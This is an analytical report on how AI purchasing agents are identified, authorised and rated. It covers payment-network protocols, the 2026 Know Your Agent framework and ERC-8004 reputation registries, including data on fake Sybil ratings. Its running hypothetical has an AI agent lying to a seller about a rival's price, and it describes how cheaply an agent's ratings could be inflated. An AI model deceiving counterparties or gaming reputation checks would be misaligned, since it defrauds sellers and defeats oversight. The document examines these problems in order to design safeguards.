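A seller can know who sent an agent without knowing what the agent is allowed to buy. The usual way to give software limited access is an OAuth token, which might let the supply agent place orders from the restaurant chain's account on a marketplace but not change the password.

These tokens can't link the agent's orders across marketplaces, because each marketplace issues its own token, which doesn't have to contain an identifier the other would recognise. Chan and colleagues point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the tokens also can't link a subagent to the agent that created it. If the supply agent gives its token to a subagent, the marketplace sees the same account and can't tell which of the two placed the order. Two agents that deal with each other directly, rather than through a website, may have no OAuth token.

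A delegation token would state the permission in a form that any seller could check. Suppose the purchasing manager lets the agent spend up to $300 on soft drinks before Friday. The token would identify the manager's company and the agent's public key, list those limits, and carry the signature of the company or of an issuer that had verified the manager's approval. A seller receiving an order for $270 of soda on Wednesday would check four things:

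- a signer it trusts signed the token;
- the token has not expired;
- the order is within the limits;
- the agent signed the order with the key in the token.

The agent could also delegate part of its permission. It might give a helper a token that lets the helper ask for prices until midnight but not buy. The helper would show the seller its own token and the agent's, and the seller would check that the helper's token grants nothing that the agent's does not. Because the tokens connect the helper, the agent and the company, a complaint about a false price could then go on the record of all three.

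Several proposals address part of this question. KYA-OS credentials specify the scope of each permission, and Hardt and Meunier's draft lists delegation tokens as one way to supply a signing key. A KYAPay payment token fixes the amount, currency and seller. *KYAPay Token Exchange* (2026) describes how an agent could exchange its KYAPay token for an ordinary OAuth token, so a shop could keep its existing login system.

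Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation. A request can carry two signatures, for instance one from an agent and one from the remote browser it uses. Meunier and Major caution that the second signature shows only that the browser forwarded the request, not that the agent authorised it to do so.

A delegation token is also evidence only about the moment when the issuer creates it. Agarwal and colleagues warn sellers not to assume that the person remains in control until the token expires.

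| Scheme | What it identifies | Who vouches | How trust ends | Record of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OAuth token | An account at one service | That service | The service cancels the token | The service's own logs |
| Web Bot Auth | A key directory, the same at every site | Whoever controls its address | The operator removes the key, and stored copies expire | Each site's own logs |
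| Agent Name Service | A name under a domain | Certificates and a public log | Others check whether the registration is current | None; the log covers registrations |
| KYA-OS | An agent's DID, at Levels 2 and 3 | Issuers of credentials | Revocation from Level 2 | Audit records at Level 3 |
| KYAPay | Principal and agent, under different codes at each seller; platform, the same everywhere | An issuer that has verified them | Tokens expire, and the issuer can refuse new ones | None; complaints to the issuer remain undefined |
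| Agent Identity Registry System | An agent, under one permanent identifier | A registrar and, at the top levels, the device's manufacturer | Keys and credentials can lapse, but nobody can revoke the identity | Left to outside services |

KYAPay can lead an investigator to a verified person but gives sellers no shared name for that person. Drake's registry provides a shared name, but it may have no person on file. Drake's design would let an operator combine the two by having an issuer verify its legal identity and sign a credential attached to the agent's permanent identifier. But this is voluntary, and an operator that planned to cheat would do better to keep using separate codes or send its agent without a signature. Meunier and Major tell sellers to infer nothing from a missing signature, because most web requests still have none.

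## What do payment networks' agent credentials certify?

An operator has little reason to sign its agent's requests if websites admit unsigned agents. Payment companies can give operators a reason, because they control the card and wallet credentials that agents need to pay. Between September 2025 and April 2026, Google, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International each published a scheme for purchases by AI agents.

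Suppose the restaurant chain's supply agent is buying 200 cans of soda, and the seller asks $1.35 each, or $270 in total. The agent falsely claims that its current supplier charges $1.00. The seller matches that price, and the agent pays $200 with the company's Visa card. If the agent would otherwise have paid the asking price, its lie cost the seller $70.

### One purchase through Visa's protocol

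Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025 (Visa, 2025). The protocol lets merchants recognise agents that Visa has approved, so an operator has to apply for approval before its agent can use the protocol.

An operator can connect to Visa directly or through an "enabler", a company that connects many operators' agents. In its developer documentation, Visa requires an enabler to submit the operator's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. The enabler must also supply a business number, such as a tax number, or identify the bank that handles the operator's card payments. An investigator would find a company much faster from these details than from an unfamiliar web domain. Visa doesn't require the enabler to name the AI model, so an operator could presumably replace the model and keep the registration.

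The operator then tests its software in two trial environments and needs Visa's approval to move on from each one. It also registers the agent with the Visa Agent Registry Service, which lets Visa check the agent's signature whenever the agent requests card credentials.

How much one can infer about an agent's conduct from this approval depends on what Visa examines. In VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, said approved agents meet the company's standards for "trust and reliability" but did not say what those standards are. Visa also declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting usually takes.

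Once Visa has approved the supply agent, the soda purchase could go as follows:

1. The purchasing manager enrols the company's card and confirms this with a passkey on a personal device. Visa replaces the card number with a token, which is a substitute number. The manager approves an instruction to buy soft drinks for up to $300.
2. The agent visits the seller's website to look at products. It signs its requests and labels them as browsing.
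3. The agent and the seller agree on a price.
4. The agent gets the payment credentials from Visa. It then sends the seller a request labelled as a payment, with signed information about the customer and the card.
5. The seller, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signatures. If they are valid, the seller takes the payment.

The signatures are stricter than Web Bot Auth requires. In Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), each signature covers the exact page as well as the website, and works only once. Operators publish their own keys under Web Bot Auth, but Lohe and Allen explain that Visa and Mastercard each host a directory of keys for the agents they have registered. A seller who finds an agent's key in Visa's directory therefore knows that Visa has admitted the agent.

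Visa groups the information the agent sends under three headings. "Agent intent" indicates that a trusted agent wants to see a product's details or buy it. "Consumer recognition" can include a Visa-signed token that identifies the customer, along with a loyalty number or the customer's device and location. "Payment information" contains either the full payment details or a digest of the card number, expiry date and security code.

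Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants that covers both networks, describes the checks on this information. The seller confirms that:

- the customer and payment data carry the same one-time number as the agent's signed request;
- the signatures fit the key that the network lists for the agent;
- the token identifying the customer is current and comes from the expected network;
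- the card details in the checkout form match the digest.

According to the guide, a valid signature on the payment data confirms that a certified agent signed the data, that nobody has altered it since, and that the agent may pay on the customer's behalf. The soda order would pass every check even though the agent lied in step 3, because none of the signed information describes what the agent said while bargaining.

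After the sale, Visa and the banks have a record of the payment, and the seller has the order and an identifier for the customer. Mastercard suggests that merchants use this identifier to open a customer record, so that they can recognise the customer next time. The cheated seller could note the lie there. But the next seller will not receive that note, because the agent's messages have no field for its history with other merchants. Sellers who pooled their notes might also break the rules, because Mastercard lists cross-merchant tracking among the risks of customer identifiers and tells merchants to use them only for their intended purpose.

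### Mastercard's evidence of what the buyer wanted

Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, sends merchants much the same signed data as Visa's. Mastercard also tells merchants that an agent cannot pay with a card the customer has saved on the merchant's site. The bank that issued the card could not distinguish such a payment from an ordinary one, so it could not apply its controls for agents. The rule should also let the network and the banks see an agent's purchases across many merchants, which no single merchant can see.

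Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification developed with Google, adds evidence of what the buyer asked for. When the buyer leaves the agent to shop alone, three layers of signatures connect the buyer's card to the purchase:

1. The company that provides the card credential signs a statement linking the customer's email address and the card's last four digits to a key on the customer's device. This statement lasts about a year.
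2. The customer's device signs the limits, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted items and the approved merchants. The signed text also contains the agent's public key. It lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
3. The agent signs the final order for the merchant and the final payment for the network. Both contain the same digest, which shows that they belong together, and both expire after about five minutes.

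If the customer approves the final order in person, the agent only passes it on and the third layer is unnecessary.

Software can check the amount and the merchant against the limits. Details such as brand, colour and size are only informational, so an agent that bought the wrong brand of soda might still pass. Each company sees only the parts it needs, with the order going to the merchant and the payment to the network. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* notes that no single participant sees the full record. This protects buyers' privacy, but it also means that nobody automatically gets a history of the agent's dealings.

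Mastercard says merchants could use the evidence in a dispute to compare what the customer authorised with what the agent did. That would help if the agent had spent $900 on a $300 instruction. In the soda case, the manager allowed up to $300, and the order was already below that limit before the lie reduced it to $200, so the evidence would support the agent.

According to Pico's *Their Own Spec Names the Gap Commit Fills* (2026), the specification states that an authorised agent may not be trustworthy. Pico is promoting a product meant to fill that gap.

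### Google's mandates and receipts

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent to the same body.

Version 0.2 of AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, divides the buyer's permission into two signed "mandates". A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods. A Payment Mandate shows that the agent may pay for that basket, and goes to the companies that handle the money.

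When the manager is present, the seller signs the final basket and price, and the manager approves them on a screen controlled by ordinary software, not an AI model. When the manager is away, the agent works from "open" mandates that the manager signed in advance. These contain limits and the agent's public key. The agent finds a basket within the limits and signs "closed" mandates for it. The seller then checks the basket against the limits and can ask for the manager to return if unsure whether it fits.

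AP2 takes these precautions because its designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might still choose bad products, but it should not be able to exceed the buyer's limits. For example, it could try to spend $600 by using one $300 mandate at two sellers. AP2 forbids an agent to use a mandate at a second seller unless the first has rejected the order, and allows the payment companies to refuse overlapping mandates.

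These rules mainly protect the buyer from the agent. They protect the seller much less when the agent does exactly what its buyer wants. The seller gets proof that the buyer authorised the order, which should help if the buyer later denies it, but no assurance that the agent bargained honestly.

AP2 leaves a fuller record than Visa's messages to merchants do. The seller signs a receipt for the Checkout Mandate, and the company that processes its payments signs one for the Payment Mandate. The seller can later produce the order documents, and the payment companies can produce the payment documents, but only the agent can produce both, unless one company plays several of these roles.

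An operator could therefore collect its agent's receipts and show them to new sellers. Eight hundred receipts would be good evidence that the agent had made 800 purchases, especially if the new seller recognised some of the signatures, but much weaker evidence that the agent was honest. The deceived soda seller would have signed a receipt too, because it accepted the order before it knew about the lie. The operator could also leave out any receipt that might raise doubts about the agent. AP2 permits wider sharing of mandates under separate agreements but does not specify how.

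Even the original parties may have trouble using the record later. Massar argues in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that AP2's mandates don't outlast the transaction and the agent that created them, but a return or warranty claim may come months later and from a different device. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the same mandates as a durable record of consent. The signatures can remain checkable for years, but only if somebody keeps the documents and the other party can get them. AP2 has no rules for keeping or retrieving them. Its designers think it would be very useful to have an automatic way to request a Checkout Mandate by its transaction number, but they have left this for later.

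AP2 also does not specify what happens after someone produces the evidence. *Verifiable Intent* excludes dispute resolution too. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that AP2 provides evidence of authorisation but no rules for escrow, collateral or reimbursement, and proposes a separate settlement system to supply them.

### Ant's trust rating

Ant International launched its Agentic Mobile Protocol for digital wallets in April 2026. Ant runs Alipay+, a network that connects these wallets to merchants. Alipay+'s *Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce* describes how a user links an agent to a wallet once, sets limits on what it can spend and where, and confirms them with a passkey. The agent can then pay within those limits without asking again, using a new credential for each payment. Alipay+ registers and validates every agent before letting it use a wallet.

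The protocol also includes an Agent Trust Rating, which Ant describes as a dynamic tool that determines whether an agent is trustworthy and controls how much autonomy it has. An agent whose rating falls might, for example, have to ask its user to confirm purchases it could previously make alone. Of the four companies' schemes, this comes closest to a track record, because an agent's treatment can change after it joins.

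Ant's announcement does not list the inputs to the proprietary rating, so it does not show whether the rating reflects conduct towards sellers. The rating would reflect that conduct if it fell when sellers reported false quotes. But if it falls only when an agent makes unusual payments or seems to be under a thief's control, an agent could repeatedly lie to sellers and still keep a perfect rating.

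Ant's other protections seem aimed at theft. Its money-back guarantee covers payment partners when someone takes over an account, but would not help a seller deceived by a genuine agent. Ant also promises wallet operators full visibility into which agents are acting and how, but describes no similar access for merchants.

| Scheme | What remains after the purchase | Who can read it | Does a merchant learn how the agent treated other merchants? |
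|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The order, a customer identifier and the payment | The seller has the order and identifier; Visa and the banks have the payment | No, the agent's messages contain no such history |
| Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | The order and payment, with signed evidence of the buyer's limits | Each company sees the part it needs | No |
| AP2 | Mandates and receipts for the order and the payment | The agent has both sets; the seller has the order; the payment companies have the payment | Only if the operator shows its receipts or the parties agree to share them, and the receipts don't cover bargaining |
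| Agentic Mobile Protocol | Payments, the agent's activity and its Agent Trust Rating | Ant has the rating; wallet companies can see the activity | Ant describes no such access |

### The framework of September 2026

On 10 September 2026, Ant, Mastercard and Visa announced that they had begun work on a shared Know Your Agent framework. In the announcement, Ant International (2026) lists three parts:

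- **Operator traceability across networks.** Each agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder or business.
- **Shared certification requirements.** The networks assess each agent against requirements for security and behaviour.
- **Continuous transaction monitoring.** The networks keep evaluating each agent, using signals about its identity and transactions, and the results inform its certification.

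The immediate benefit would be fewer registrations. Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant's chief innovation officer, told CNBC that an agent registered with Ant would not need to register again with Visa or Mastercard, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. But each network will keep its own verification process and make its own decisions. Visa could presumably accept Ant's registration of an agent and still refuse the agent, without binding Mastercard to do the same.

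The three companies will work through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. The platform brings together financial institutions, technology companies and researchers to develop AI for financial services. The companies' work there covers payments in Singapore and builds on a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The announcement gives no date for a specification or a pilot and does not name a body to govern the framework. At the time of the announcement, the companies had committed only to explore common principles.

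### Could monitoring become a portable track record?

The framework could provide much of what a portable track record needs. Traceability would make it harder for an operator to escape a bad record by registering the same agent with another network. Monitoring would give the networks fresh evidence about each agent, and they are well placed to collect it. If one network handles an agent's payments to 500 sellers, it sees all 500 purchases, while a seller the agent bought from once sees only that purchase. Yang also expects the industry to use "richer signals", including agents' behaviour and how well they carry out tasks.

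However, a payment network mostly has data on payments, including the amount, the time, the merchant and whether the cardholder later disputes the charge. In the soda case, it has a record of a $200 payment, within the limit, from a customer who is pleased with the price.

Monitoring based on signals such as dispute rates could even rank a dishonest agent above an honest one. Suppose one agent lies about a rival's price in 100 of its 1,000 purchases, but its customers get good deals and dispute only two charges. Another agent never lies, but its customers dispute ten charges out of 1,000 because it bought the wrong size. The dishonest agent would have a dispute rate of 0.2% and the honest one a rate of 1%. That ranking suits a network that wants to protect cardholders, but a seller deciding whether to believe an agent's claim about a rival's price would want the opposite ranking.

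The shared certification requirements might close this gap, since they are supposed to cover behaviour as well as security. The announcement says only that certified agents should operate "as expected", without specifying whose expectations count. A cardholder might expect an agent to get the lowest price it can. To find out whether agents deal fairly with sellers, the networks would need to take reports of bad conduct from sellers and check them, because a seller who regretted a discount might lie.

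If the networks did this, an agent's conduct could affect where it can buy, even if no seller read its record. An agent that lost its certification might be unable to get card credentials for any merchant on that network, which would probably hurt its operator more than a few bad reviews. For serious fraud, this could work better than a public rating, which some sellers would ignore.

Expulsion is poorly suited to smaller offences. A network is unlikely to expel an agent over one false quote of 35 cents a can, and if it does nothing, the next seller sees the same valid signature as before. A seller who learns only that an agent is certified can't distinguish one with a spotless history from one that narrowly avoided expulsion. If the network expels the agent and removes its key, the next seller may be unable to tell it from an agent that never registered.

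Relying on certification would also give the networks a lot of power. VentureBeat suggests that Visa's approval process could favour large technology companies over startups, or that Visa could face pressure to block competitors' agents. An operator that lost its certification because of a false report would need a way to contest the decision.

Sharif proposes a more open design in an individual draft submitted to the IETF. It would score agents partly on their past behaviour, use the score to set their spending limits, and let other platforms look it up. This would be much closer to a portable record than what the networks announced. The draft still focuses on financial behaviour, though, so a seller would need to know whether a good score meant honest bargaining or only orderly payments.

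### Is it enough to find the operator?

The networks can reply that sellers don't need to see an agent's history if they can hold somebody responsible for what it does. In PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, Birwadker describes a "root of trust" that links a verified consumer or business to the agent, the payment credential and the limits of the agent's authority. The September announcement also presents traceability as a way to attribute an agent's actions clearly. Once a seller or network knows who is behind an agent, existing rules on contracts, fraud and payment disputes can apply to that person or company.

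This approach has advantages over a public rating. Nobody has to reduce an agent's honesty to a score, an honest newcomer doesn't start at a disadvantage, and buyers' purchases stay private. The networks' evidence can also settle disputes over the three questions Kaushik lists: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. If the supply agent spends $900 on a $300 instruction, signed mandates could resolve all three. They could also protect a seller whose customer falsely denies having approved an order.

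The false quote is harder to deal with in this way. The seller would first have to discover that the quote was false, then prove it with messages that the payment protocols do not keep. Even with proof, pursuing a $70 loss would not be worthwhile if it took two hours of a manager's time at $40 an hour. An operator whose agents did this to 1,000 sellers could gain $70,000 without giving any one seller enough reason to pursue a claim. A shared record would be most useful in cases like this, because 1,000 small complaints about one operator would reveal a pattern that no single seller could see.

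Whom an agent is traced to also matters. The announcement allows an agent to be linked to an operator, a cardholder or a business. Suppose a software company runs agents for 100 customers and has instructed every agent to bluff. If the agents are linked to the cardholders, a network will see perhaps one complaint about each customer. If they are linked to the software company, it will see 100 complaints about the one party that can change the instructions.

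Finally, a seller who has found the responsible party still needs a rule that makes that party pay. When Visa launched its protocol, Birwadker did not explain how the company would handle disputes over unauthorised purchases by agents, and VentureBeat reported that Visa had not yet published detailed guidance. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the protocol aims to provide evidence that helps payment networks establish who is liable. American Express may find disputes easier to handle because it both issues its cards and runs the network, an arrangement that allows tighter dispute management, according to Mastercard's guide. But a rule about unauthorised purchases would not cover the soda seller, whose customer authorised the purchase and has no complaint about it.

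## How do public blockchain registries rate agents, and what have they recorded?

The payment networks share evidence about an agent only with the companies involved in each purchase. On a public registry, the cheated soda seller could post a complaint that every later seller could read. The first widely deployed registry of this kind follows ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard that makes an agent's identity a token its owner can sell.

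A blockchain is a database that many computers keep copies of, so no single company can quietly change or delete its contents. Ethereum and similar blockchains run programs called smart contracts, which anyone can use by sending a transaction from an account, known as an address, and paying a small fee. Creating an address is free and doesn't require a name.

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed ERC-8004 in August 2025. According to The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week*, De Rossi is head of AI at the wallet company MetaMask and Crapis is AI lead at the Ethereum Foundation. The contracts launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Separate copies launched a few days later on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, two blockchains with lower fees.

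### Three registries

The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file. The file contains the agent's name, a description, and the web addresses of its services. An owner can register an agent without a link and add one later. Nobody checks the file. According to the text Ethereum publishes, the standard cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless.

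The Reputation Registry holds the ratings. Suppose the restaurant chain has registered its supply agent and the soda seller wants to report the false quote. A developer guide from Quicknode (2026) shows the eight fields that the seller's software would fill in:

- the agent's number;
- a value, which can be negative, and its number of decimal places;
- two tags, which describe what the value measures;
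- the address of the service that the rating is about;
- a link to a file with more detail, and a digest of that file.

The seller might enter the value 10 and the tag "honesty", then link to a file containing the agent's emails. The contract stores the value, the decimal places and the tags. The link and the file's digest go into the transaction log, and the file stays where the seller put it. A reader could use the digest to detect any change to the emails, but not to recover them if the seller's website closes.

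The seller can withdraw the rating, which marks it as withdrawn without erasing it. Anyone can attach a response. For example, the restaurant chain could add proof of a refund, or a third party could label the rating as spam.

Early drafts let an agent decide who could rate it. The agent would authorise a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task, so an agent that planned to cheat could have withheld the authorisation. The contract now in use accepts ratings from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators. Clients can therefore complain without the agent's permission, but so can a rival that has never dealt with the agent. The owner can also praise its own agent from a second address.

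Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows a rating from the day after the launch. It gives agent 14645 a value of 80, with no tags or proof of payment. The comment reads: "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." About half an hour later, the same agent received a second rating of 84, with a comment praising an AI agent's feedback for including reasoning. A seller could not learn from either rating what the agent had done for anyone.

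The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner or operator names a validator and links to the task's inputs and outputs, and the validator answers with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the task with its own money at stake, check a mathematical proof that a certain model produced the output, or rely on a secure chip's report of which program ran.

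In Ethereum's forum thread on the standard, a project called AgentChain describes a way to check a long computation. A worker deposits collateral and posts its result. If somebody disputes the result within 24 hours, the two sides compare their intermediate results to find the eighth of the computation where they first disagree. They then repeat this within that eighth. Eleven rounds can narrow 4 billion steps to one, because 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. A contract settles that one step, and whoever was wrong loses the deposit. AgentChain has connected this procedure to the registry's interface on a test network.

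This works for computations that anyone can repeat, but repeating the supply agent's computation would not show what its supplier charged. Another developer in the thread runs a validator that gives opinions instead, such as a score of 78 out of 100 for an action an agent proposes. The developer acknowledges that nobody can objectively penalise a single opinion, so this kind of validator would need a good track record of its own. An agent that meant to lie could also choose not to request validation.

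### Who works out the score?

ERC-8004's summary function averages only the ratings from reviewers the user has listed. The standard doesn't define an overall score for an agent, so a seller looking up the supply agent would already have to know which reviewers to trust.

The designers deliberately left scoring to others. In their first draft, they predicted that it would mostly happen outside the blockchain, where specialised companies could use more sophisticated methods. In the later text, they also expect some of these companies to rate the reviewers. A seller would then choose a scoring service, much as a lender chooses a credit bureau, and every service would work from the same public ratings. How well this works depends on what those ratings contain.

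### What the registries contained in May 2026

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues examined the registries on Ethereum, BSC and Base from their launch to 13 May 2026. They collected every registration and rating, the files these linked to, and the fees people had paid, along with payments made through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services in digital dollars. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 ratings.

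| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
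| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most agents are registered with little more than a number. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. On BSC, most had a valid file, but few of these files listed a service, and tens of thousands of agents shared the same description of a trading agent. Some bulk registration is legitimate. For example, an account associated with the Nookplot platform registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses.

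Even a declared service may not work. On 30 November 2026, ASPERN, a commercial tracker of agents and automated investment funds, contacted 2,088 hosts where agents were supposed to be running, and 279 of them (13%) responded successfully.

Many agents with empty registry entries still have ratings. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file when the study ended. It seems unlikely that customers found these agents through the registry or were able to judge their work.

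The ratings rarely point to a transaction. Reviewers can include a proof of payment or a task number in the linked file, but almost none did. Because honest reviewers might leave these out, Xiong and colleagues also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. This check would miss customers who used a free service, paid in another currency, or paid from a different address. But it could also overcount customers, because a payment to one agent counted as support for a rating of any other.

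### How the study identified Sybils

A new address normally can't send a transaction until somebody sends it money for the fee. Xiong and colleagues used this to look for reviewers controlled by the same party. They traced each reviewer to the address that first funded it, then to that address's first funder, and so on back to the start of the funding chain. If address A first funded B, and B first funded C, then B and C belong to A's group. The study joined groups across blockchains when the same address had funded reviewers on more than one, and it flagged reviewers who shared a funder in this way.

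Some of the groups behave much as a single operator would. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of the group's ratings were exactly 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

But strangers can share a funder too. Two people who buy cryptocurrency on the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's address. The study excluded smart contracts as funders because they are often shared infrastructure, but it does not describe a similar exclusion for exchanges, which can pay out from ordinary addresses. A platform that gives its new users money for fees would also make them look like one party. Tracing the money back through several addresses increases the risk of such mistakes, because a longer chain is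 more likely to reach an exchange.

Only 770 ratings on Base included a payment proof, and the study flagged 713 of them (92.6%), the same rate as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that claiming a payment is no sign of honesty, since the contract doesn't check the claim. But they found the payments cited by 669 of these ratings on the blockchain, nearly all through one marketplace's escrow account, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings cite a real payment. These are hard to judge, because some may come from real customers of that marketplace who happened to share a funder, and others from operators who paid their own agents to make the ratings look better.

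A group under common control may also have a purpose other than praising its own agents. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other ratings. On BSC, they lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, which an owner seeking praise would not want. The BSC ratings might instead come from a company that scores agents automatically from many addresses. Those scores could be sincere, but an average would still count one company's opinion many times.

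The method can also miss Sybils, for example if an attacker funds each address from a different exchange. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 addresses, each of which gave ratings of 100 to ten agents. Only one of the 80 ever sent another transaction. Xiong and colleagues needed a separate check to find this group because their main flag excludes funding from smart contracts.

The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, especially the 90.6% on Base. The broader finding is better supported because it doesn't depend on the flag alone. On BSC, all the ratings came from 76 addresses, and on Base, nearly all came from addresses with no sign of ever having paid an agent.

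### What it costs to change a score

Suppose the supply agent has ten ratings that average 85, and sellers give better terms to agents with an average of at least 90. The operator can reach that threshold by adding five ratings of 100 from new addresses. This raises the total from 850 over ten ratings to 1,350 over 15, an average of 90.

An agent with n ratings averaging m needs n × (t − m) / (100 − t) ratings of 100 to raise its average to t. For example, an agent with 10 ratings averaging 85 needs 10 × 5 / 10 = 5 ratings of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues applied this formula to agents whose ratings seemed to use a scale from 0 to 100. To reach 90, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one more perfect rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

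The median fee for one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base, so the five fake ratings would cost a little over a cent on Base. A long history offers only a little protection. If the agent had 800 ratings averaging 85, it would need 400 fake ones, which would cost $1.08 on Base, far less than the $70 its principal saved from the lie about the soda price alone.

This is even easier because the contract accepts values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. A single rating of 140 would also raise the average of the agent with ten ratings to 90, and a single rating of −850 would lower it to zero. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero.

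A scoring service could ignore values outside an agreed range, but the standard doesn't set one. Most of the values above 100 on Base had the tag "revenues" and apparently recorded how much money an agent had made, so they were not attacks. Another 957 ratings on Base, with the tag "miner-vouch", all had the value 1, which presumably means "yes". Averaging only ratings with the same tag doesn't always help, because some reviewers on Ethereum used the tag "review" for marks out of 5 and others used it for marks out of 100. An agent with 5 out of 5 from one reviewer and 60 out of 100 from another would have an average of 32.5.

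Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a rating with the money that might depend on it. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the cost of one rating. This ratio is a rough guide to the incentive to cheat, because the $0.70 is past income and a fake rating might not bring in any more. The figure also leaves out payments through escrow and payments to wallets that several agents share, so the true amounts may be larger.

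The low median of 70 cents also suggests that few customers were relying on these ratings yet, and that anyone producing thousands of them was probably not trying to win customers for a particular agent. The registries have so far had little testing in conditions where a good score is worth thousands of dollars and the incentive to fake one is much stronger.

### Growth since May

The registries have grown quickly. The updated survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026, and 505,567 calls to the feedback function from 21,872 addresses, an average of 23 calls per address. The registration and call totals are about three times those of the May study, though part of the increase comes from including 13 more blockchains.

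ASPERN's live count from around the end of November is much higher, at 2,358,039 registrations and 911,582 ratings. Its figures are not directly comparable with the academic ones, because it may cover different blockchains and count differently. Ten addresses account for 34% of its ratings, which suggests that a few reviewers still write a large share of them.

ASPERN also found ratings for 236,802 agents, about a tenth of those registered. Of the rated agents, 92% had exactly one reviewer. A seller dealing with one of these agents can't compare opinions or discard an outlier, so it has to trust that reviewer or treat the agent as having no record.

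*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis posted on Ethereum's research forum, looked at who rates whom. It found that most feedback came from ordinary accounts and that agents rarely interacted with one another. It also found that agents' activity outside the blockchain leaves measurable traces in the registries, which it attributes to busier agents having more chances to receive feedback. The amount of feedback may therefore indicate how active an agent is, even when the scores are a poor guide to how well it behaves.

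### Can filtering rescue the ratings?

The designers can reply that the ratings were never meant to be averaged without filtering. The standard warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks, and it describes its contribution as making feedback public in a common format so that others can build reputation systems on it. By that argument, the study measured raw feedback rather than a reputation system built from it.

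This defence of the design is reasonable, because a single official formula would give cheaters a fixed target, whereas competing services can change their methods when someone learns to game them. Such services have begun to appear. Helixa, for example, calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the plain average. A seller who used a good service would never see most of the fake ratings.

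Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the designers intended this, and they shared their findings with the Ethereum team before finishing the paper. But they object that the defences are not yet in place. The system for rating reviewers doesn't exist, tags have no fixed meaning, and a scoring service that relies on the registry has to start from the same doubtful ratings as everyone else.

The last objection seems the most serious. Filtering works when a registry holds many honest ratings among the fake ones. If the study's flags are roughly right, a perfect filter would leave 24,822 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base with no ratings. The study had no reason to flag the remaining ratings, but they may not be honest, and most of them don't cite a transaction either. A scoring service could add other evidence, such as payments or its own tests, but then its score would depend little on the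 public ratings.

### Six proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard:

1. Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it from search results.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit and range, and reject values outside the range.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or something similar, and limit how much any one reviewer can count.
4. Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
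5. Make it more expensive to influence a score when more money depends on it, for instance by requiring a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose.
6. Group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

The first two are mostly routine, and some projects already do part of this. For example, one modified version of the contracts limits values to between 0 and 100.

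The third recommendation would stop the cheapest attacks. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times, which a per-reviewer cap would make pointless. A median would also limit the effect of the five fake ratings in the earlier example. With ten honest ratings and five fake ratings of 100, the median is the third-highest honest rating. But with eleven fake ratings the median becomes 100, and eleven ratings on Base cost about three cents. A median therefore helps only if it is hard for one attacker to pose as many reviewers, which is the purpose of the last three recommendations.

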